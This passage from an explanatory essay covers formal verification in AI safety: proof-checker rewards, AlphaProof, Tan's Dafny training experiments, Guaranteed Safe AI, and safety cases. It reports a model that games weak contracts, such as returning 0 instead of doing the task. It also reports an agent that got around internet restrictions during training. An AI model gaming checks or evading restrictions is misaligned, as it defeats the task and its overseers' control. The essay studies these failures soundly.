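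Verifying outputs avoids the size obstacle completely, because checking a proof works the same way whether a person, a small network or an enormous one wrote it. It only partly avoids the specification obstacle. People can often state what a program should do more precisely than what safe conversation is, but specifying a program can still be hard. Tan gives the example of the Liquid Tensor Experiment in mathematics, where a team of experts took a month just to translate the statement of one key theorem into a proof assistant's language.

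### Using a proof checker as the reward

Developers can also use the checker's verdict to train the model. The model attempts a problem, the checker accepts or rejects the attempt, and reinforcement learning makes accepted attempts more likely. This training-verification loop is one way to guide a model's updates with formal methods, a use that Singh and Chawla foresee. Unlike certified training, it verifies individual outputs but not the model's weights.

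#### AlphaProof

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof learned to prove theorems in Lean, a language for mathematics in which a small program called the kernel checks every step. It needed far more problems than people could translate into Lean by hand, so its developers relied on automatically generated ones. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) puts the training set at 80 million problems.

For especially hard problems, AlphaProof uses *test-time reinforcement learning*. It generates variations of the problem, then trains on them and the original instead of the general collection of problems. This lets it learn from easier variations before it proves the original theorem.

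At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three problems, including the hardest one. Together with AlphaGeometry 2, a system for geometry, it reached the silver-medal standard. Heydari and Leowald report that Aristotle, from the company Harmonic, solved five of the six problems at the 2025 Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that Seed-Prover 1.5 solved 11 of the 12 problems in the 2025 Putnam, a difficult competition for university students, and that two other systems solved all 12.

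*Lectures on AI for Mathematics* says that checking by the Lean kernel completely eliminates "hallucinations". That is fair for the proofs themselves, if the kernel has no bugs. But the Lean statement of a problem must also match the problem people care about, or the system will have proved something else.

#### Training on verified programs

Tan tried the same idea with software. In the programming language Dafny, a developer writes a contract for each piece of code that states which inputs are permitted and what must be true of the result. Dafny's verifier then tries to prove that the code satisfies the contract for every permitted input.

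In the first experiment, the model received a description of a task and a contract, and had to write the missing code. There were 618 tasks for training and 265 for validation. For each training task, the model wrote eight programs, which earned these rewards:

- 1 if the program satisfied its contract
- 0.1 if it compiled but the verifier couldn't prove the contract
- 0 otherwise, or if the model had altered the contract or switched off verification

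The training method compares each program's reward with the average for its group of eight. If one program earns 1 and the rest earn 0, the average is 0.125, so training makes the successful program more likely and the others less likely. If all eight earn 0, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from that task. The partial reward of 0.1 gives a weak model something to learn from before it can write programs that pass.

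After about 200,000 calls to the verifier, training seemed to have worked very well. The average reward on validation tasks rose from 0.022 to a peak of 0.581. Programs that only compiled also earned a little, so between 53% and 58% of the model's programs satisfied their contracts at the peak.

### Passing the check without doing the task

Tan then looked at the model's programs. Many that passed were very short, and some didn't do what the task described. One task asked for a calculation about packing cowbells, but the contract required only that the result be zero or more. The model's program returned 0, which satisfied the contract for every input, so Dafny's verdict was correct.

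Another task asked for the area of a farm left after some of it had been used. The contract included a helper function that already calculated this area, and it required the result to equal the function's output. The model called the function. This answer was right, but the model had learned nothing about how to calculate it.

In these examples, training produced programs that exploited weak contracts but none that fooled Dafny, which fits the earlier argument about sound verifiers. Tan examined programs for only five validation tasks in this way, so the study doesn't show how much of the 0.581 came from such shortcuts.

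A badly translated problem does less damage in mathematics, because AlphaProof still practises writing valid proofs when it proves the wrong theorem during training. By contrast, a language model that returns 0 for a packing problem is practising ignoring the request.

#### Better contracts, lower scores

To find better tasks, Tan had another language model, Claude Opus 4.5, score 2,334 Dafny tasks for difficulty, for how well the contract matched the description, and for how much of the solution the contract gave away. Only 1,149 passed. Of the 677 from APPS, the collection behind the first experiment, 196 passed. (The filter also removed tasks that were too easy, so not every rejected task had a bad contract.)

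On the filtered tasks, the average reward rose from 0.003 to 0.247, then fell to 0.097 by the end of the run. The model was much worse at writing verified programs than it had seemed in the first experiment.

Tan then let the model make up to four attempts at each task. After a failure, it received its last program and the verifier's error messages. Success on the first attempt earned a reward of 1, and success on the second earned 0.75, with the reward falling to about 0.42 by the fourth. Altering the contract or switching off verification now carried a penalty of 0.5. With this method, the share of filtered tasks for which the model wrote a verified program rose from 9.7% to 31.1%.

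This is an improvement on a harder set of tasks, but the contracts must still be taken partly on trust. Although each program had to be proved to meet its contract, a language model judged informally whether the contract matched its description. The filter also allowed contracts that gave away part of the solution.

### What the training guarantees

Training against a proof checker changes how often a model produces correct outputs, but it doesn't guarantee that any particular output will be correct. A model that passes 31% of test tasks fails most of them, and even a model that passed every test task could fail the next one.

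If developers run the checker again whenever someone uses the model and reject every output that doesn't pass, users receive only programs that satisfy their contracts, however unreliable the model is. Better training makes this practical by reducing the number of failed attempts, but the guarantee comes from the final check. The checker works like a shield, except that it can't always supply a safe replacement for a rejected output.

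A checker can be valuable even without training. In another part of the thesis, Tan left a model's weights unchanged and gave it software that divided Lean problems into smaller goals and used the verifier's feedback to guide each attempt. On a pilot set, the pass rate rose from 46.2% with simple repair of failed attempts to 69.2%. (Both figures are multiples of 1/13, so the set may have been very small.)

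Neither use of the checker covers what a model does outside the checked output. A model that writes correct proofs can still give harmful advice in conversation, because no proof checker examines that advice. A program can also satisfy its contract and still do harm, for example by deleting every file in a folder.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, the 2024 position paper by Dalrymple and colleagues mentioned earlier, proposes a way to extend formal guarantees to an AI system's effects on the world. It combines three things:

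- a **world model**, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings
- a **safety specification**, which states which effects are acceptable
- a **verifier**, which produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model

The shield for the hot-water tank is a small example. Its world model is the set of limits on water flow, and its specification is that the tank never overflows or runs dry.

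Suppose a language model writes a program to control the valve. The verifier could check that program against the same world model and specification without examining the language model's weights, which would avoid the size obstacle in the same way a proof checker for mathematics does. However, somebody still has to write the specification, and the world model now has to be right as well. Both are easy to write for a water tank, but nobody knows how to write either for an AI system that gives medical advice or manages a company.

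The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set up the Safeguarded AI programme to develop tools for this approach, with Dalrymple as its first director.

### The case against relying on proofs

Hatfield-Dodds (2024) criticises several versions of the idea in *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He maintains Hypothesis, a widely used tool for testing Python programs against general properties. He says he likes formal verification and wants it included in a wider mix of safety methods, but he argues that some papers claim too much for it.

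He first objects that nobody can usefully verify the weights of even a small language model with a few billion parameters. The competition results support this. He also argues that if a verifier treats a computer's rounded numbers as exact, its conclusions are "completely irrelevant". This is an overstatement, at least for a network that its own developers trained with a reasonable margin, as discussed earlier.

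#### Does a world model just move the problem?

Hatfield-Dodds's second objection is to Guaranteed Safe AI. A proof that relies on a world model is convincing only if the world model is accurate enough, so he thinks the proposal moves the problem to the world model without solving it. He would prefer researchers to spend the time working out directly what could go wrong.

Hatfield-Dodds takes his example from a paper by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro. He says they proposed that machines that make DNA should have to prove that each sequence is safe for humans. He compares this to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology, because biologists don't know what much of the body's own genetic material does.

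One reply is that a narrower requirement would still be useful. A machine could be required to refuse every sequence on a list of known pathogens, and engineers could verify the software that compares sequences with the list. That would be a realistic use of formal methods and might prevent some attacks. But it wouldn't stop someone from making a dangerous sequence that isn't on the list, which is the harder problem the broader requirement was meant to solve.

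Another reply is that moving a problem can be progress. In the river example, one simple fact about the current implied, though not obviously, that the robot had to stay out of the river altogether. Writing down a world model also gives critics a definite list of assumptions to challenge. These advantages are greatest where engineers already have good equations, as they do for tanks and vehicles, and smallest where the important thing to model is human behaviour.

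Even with good equations, a proof about a physical machine needs accurate measurements of the machine's starting conditions, and someone has to confirm that the actual machine matches the description in the proof. For this reason, engineers who model bridges and aircraft usually treat their results as estimates. A proof that the chance of harm stays below some limit would allow for uncertainty inside the world model, but not for the possibility that the model itself is wrong.

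#### Can verified tools replace general AI?

The third proposal that Hatfield-Dodds criticises is to use AI mainly to write formally verified software. He supports this work but doesn't think it can replace research on the safety of general AI systems. Machine learning does some tasks better than any software people can specify, so he expects developers to keep using it for them. He also thinks a tool that only answers questions can easily become an agent if someone repeatedly asks it for the best next action and automatically carries out the answer.

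He gave the talk in October 2024, and AI systems have since become much better at writing proofs, as the Putnam results show. This makes verified software cheaper and strengthens the case for producing more of it. It does much less to answer his other objections, because a better prover doesn't establish whether a world model is accurate or a specification is complete.

Some advocates of formal methods now accept that verifying the networks themselves will not work. They would rather verify the ordinary software around an AI system, such as the programs that control its access to other computers, or let the system act only through code that it can prove correct. This goal is more modest and more achievable, since people can specify what much of that software should do. These advocates see it as one of several layers of protection. An attacker might still exploit something that the specification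 leaves out, such as the time a computer takes to respond.

### Safety cases for training runs

When to check a model now matters for informal checks too. In September 2026, OpenAI said that developers should have to produce a safety case before a frontier training run continues. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular purpose. It can include a formal proof, but for a language model it has to rely mainly on tests, monitoring and expert judgement.

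That same month, OpenAI stopped a training run after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access. A language model that learns by using tools can affect outside systems during training, which makes it more like a robot than an image classifier in this respect. A safety case for its training run has to cover what the model could do before training ends, including whether it could get around its restrictions.

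Such a safety case is not a formal proof, and a reviewer can accept one that turns out to be wrong. Formal methods could still support parts of the case. "The agent can connect only to these addresses" is a much simpler property than "the agent is safe", and it concerns ordinary network software, which engineers already know how to verify. A proof of this property wouldn't cover what the agent might do through an allowed address.
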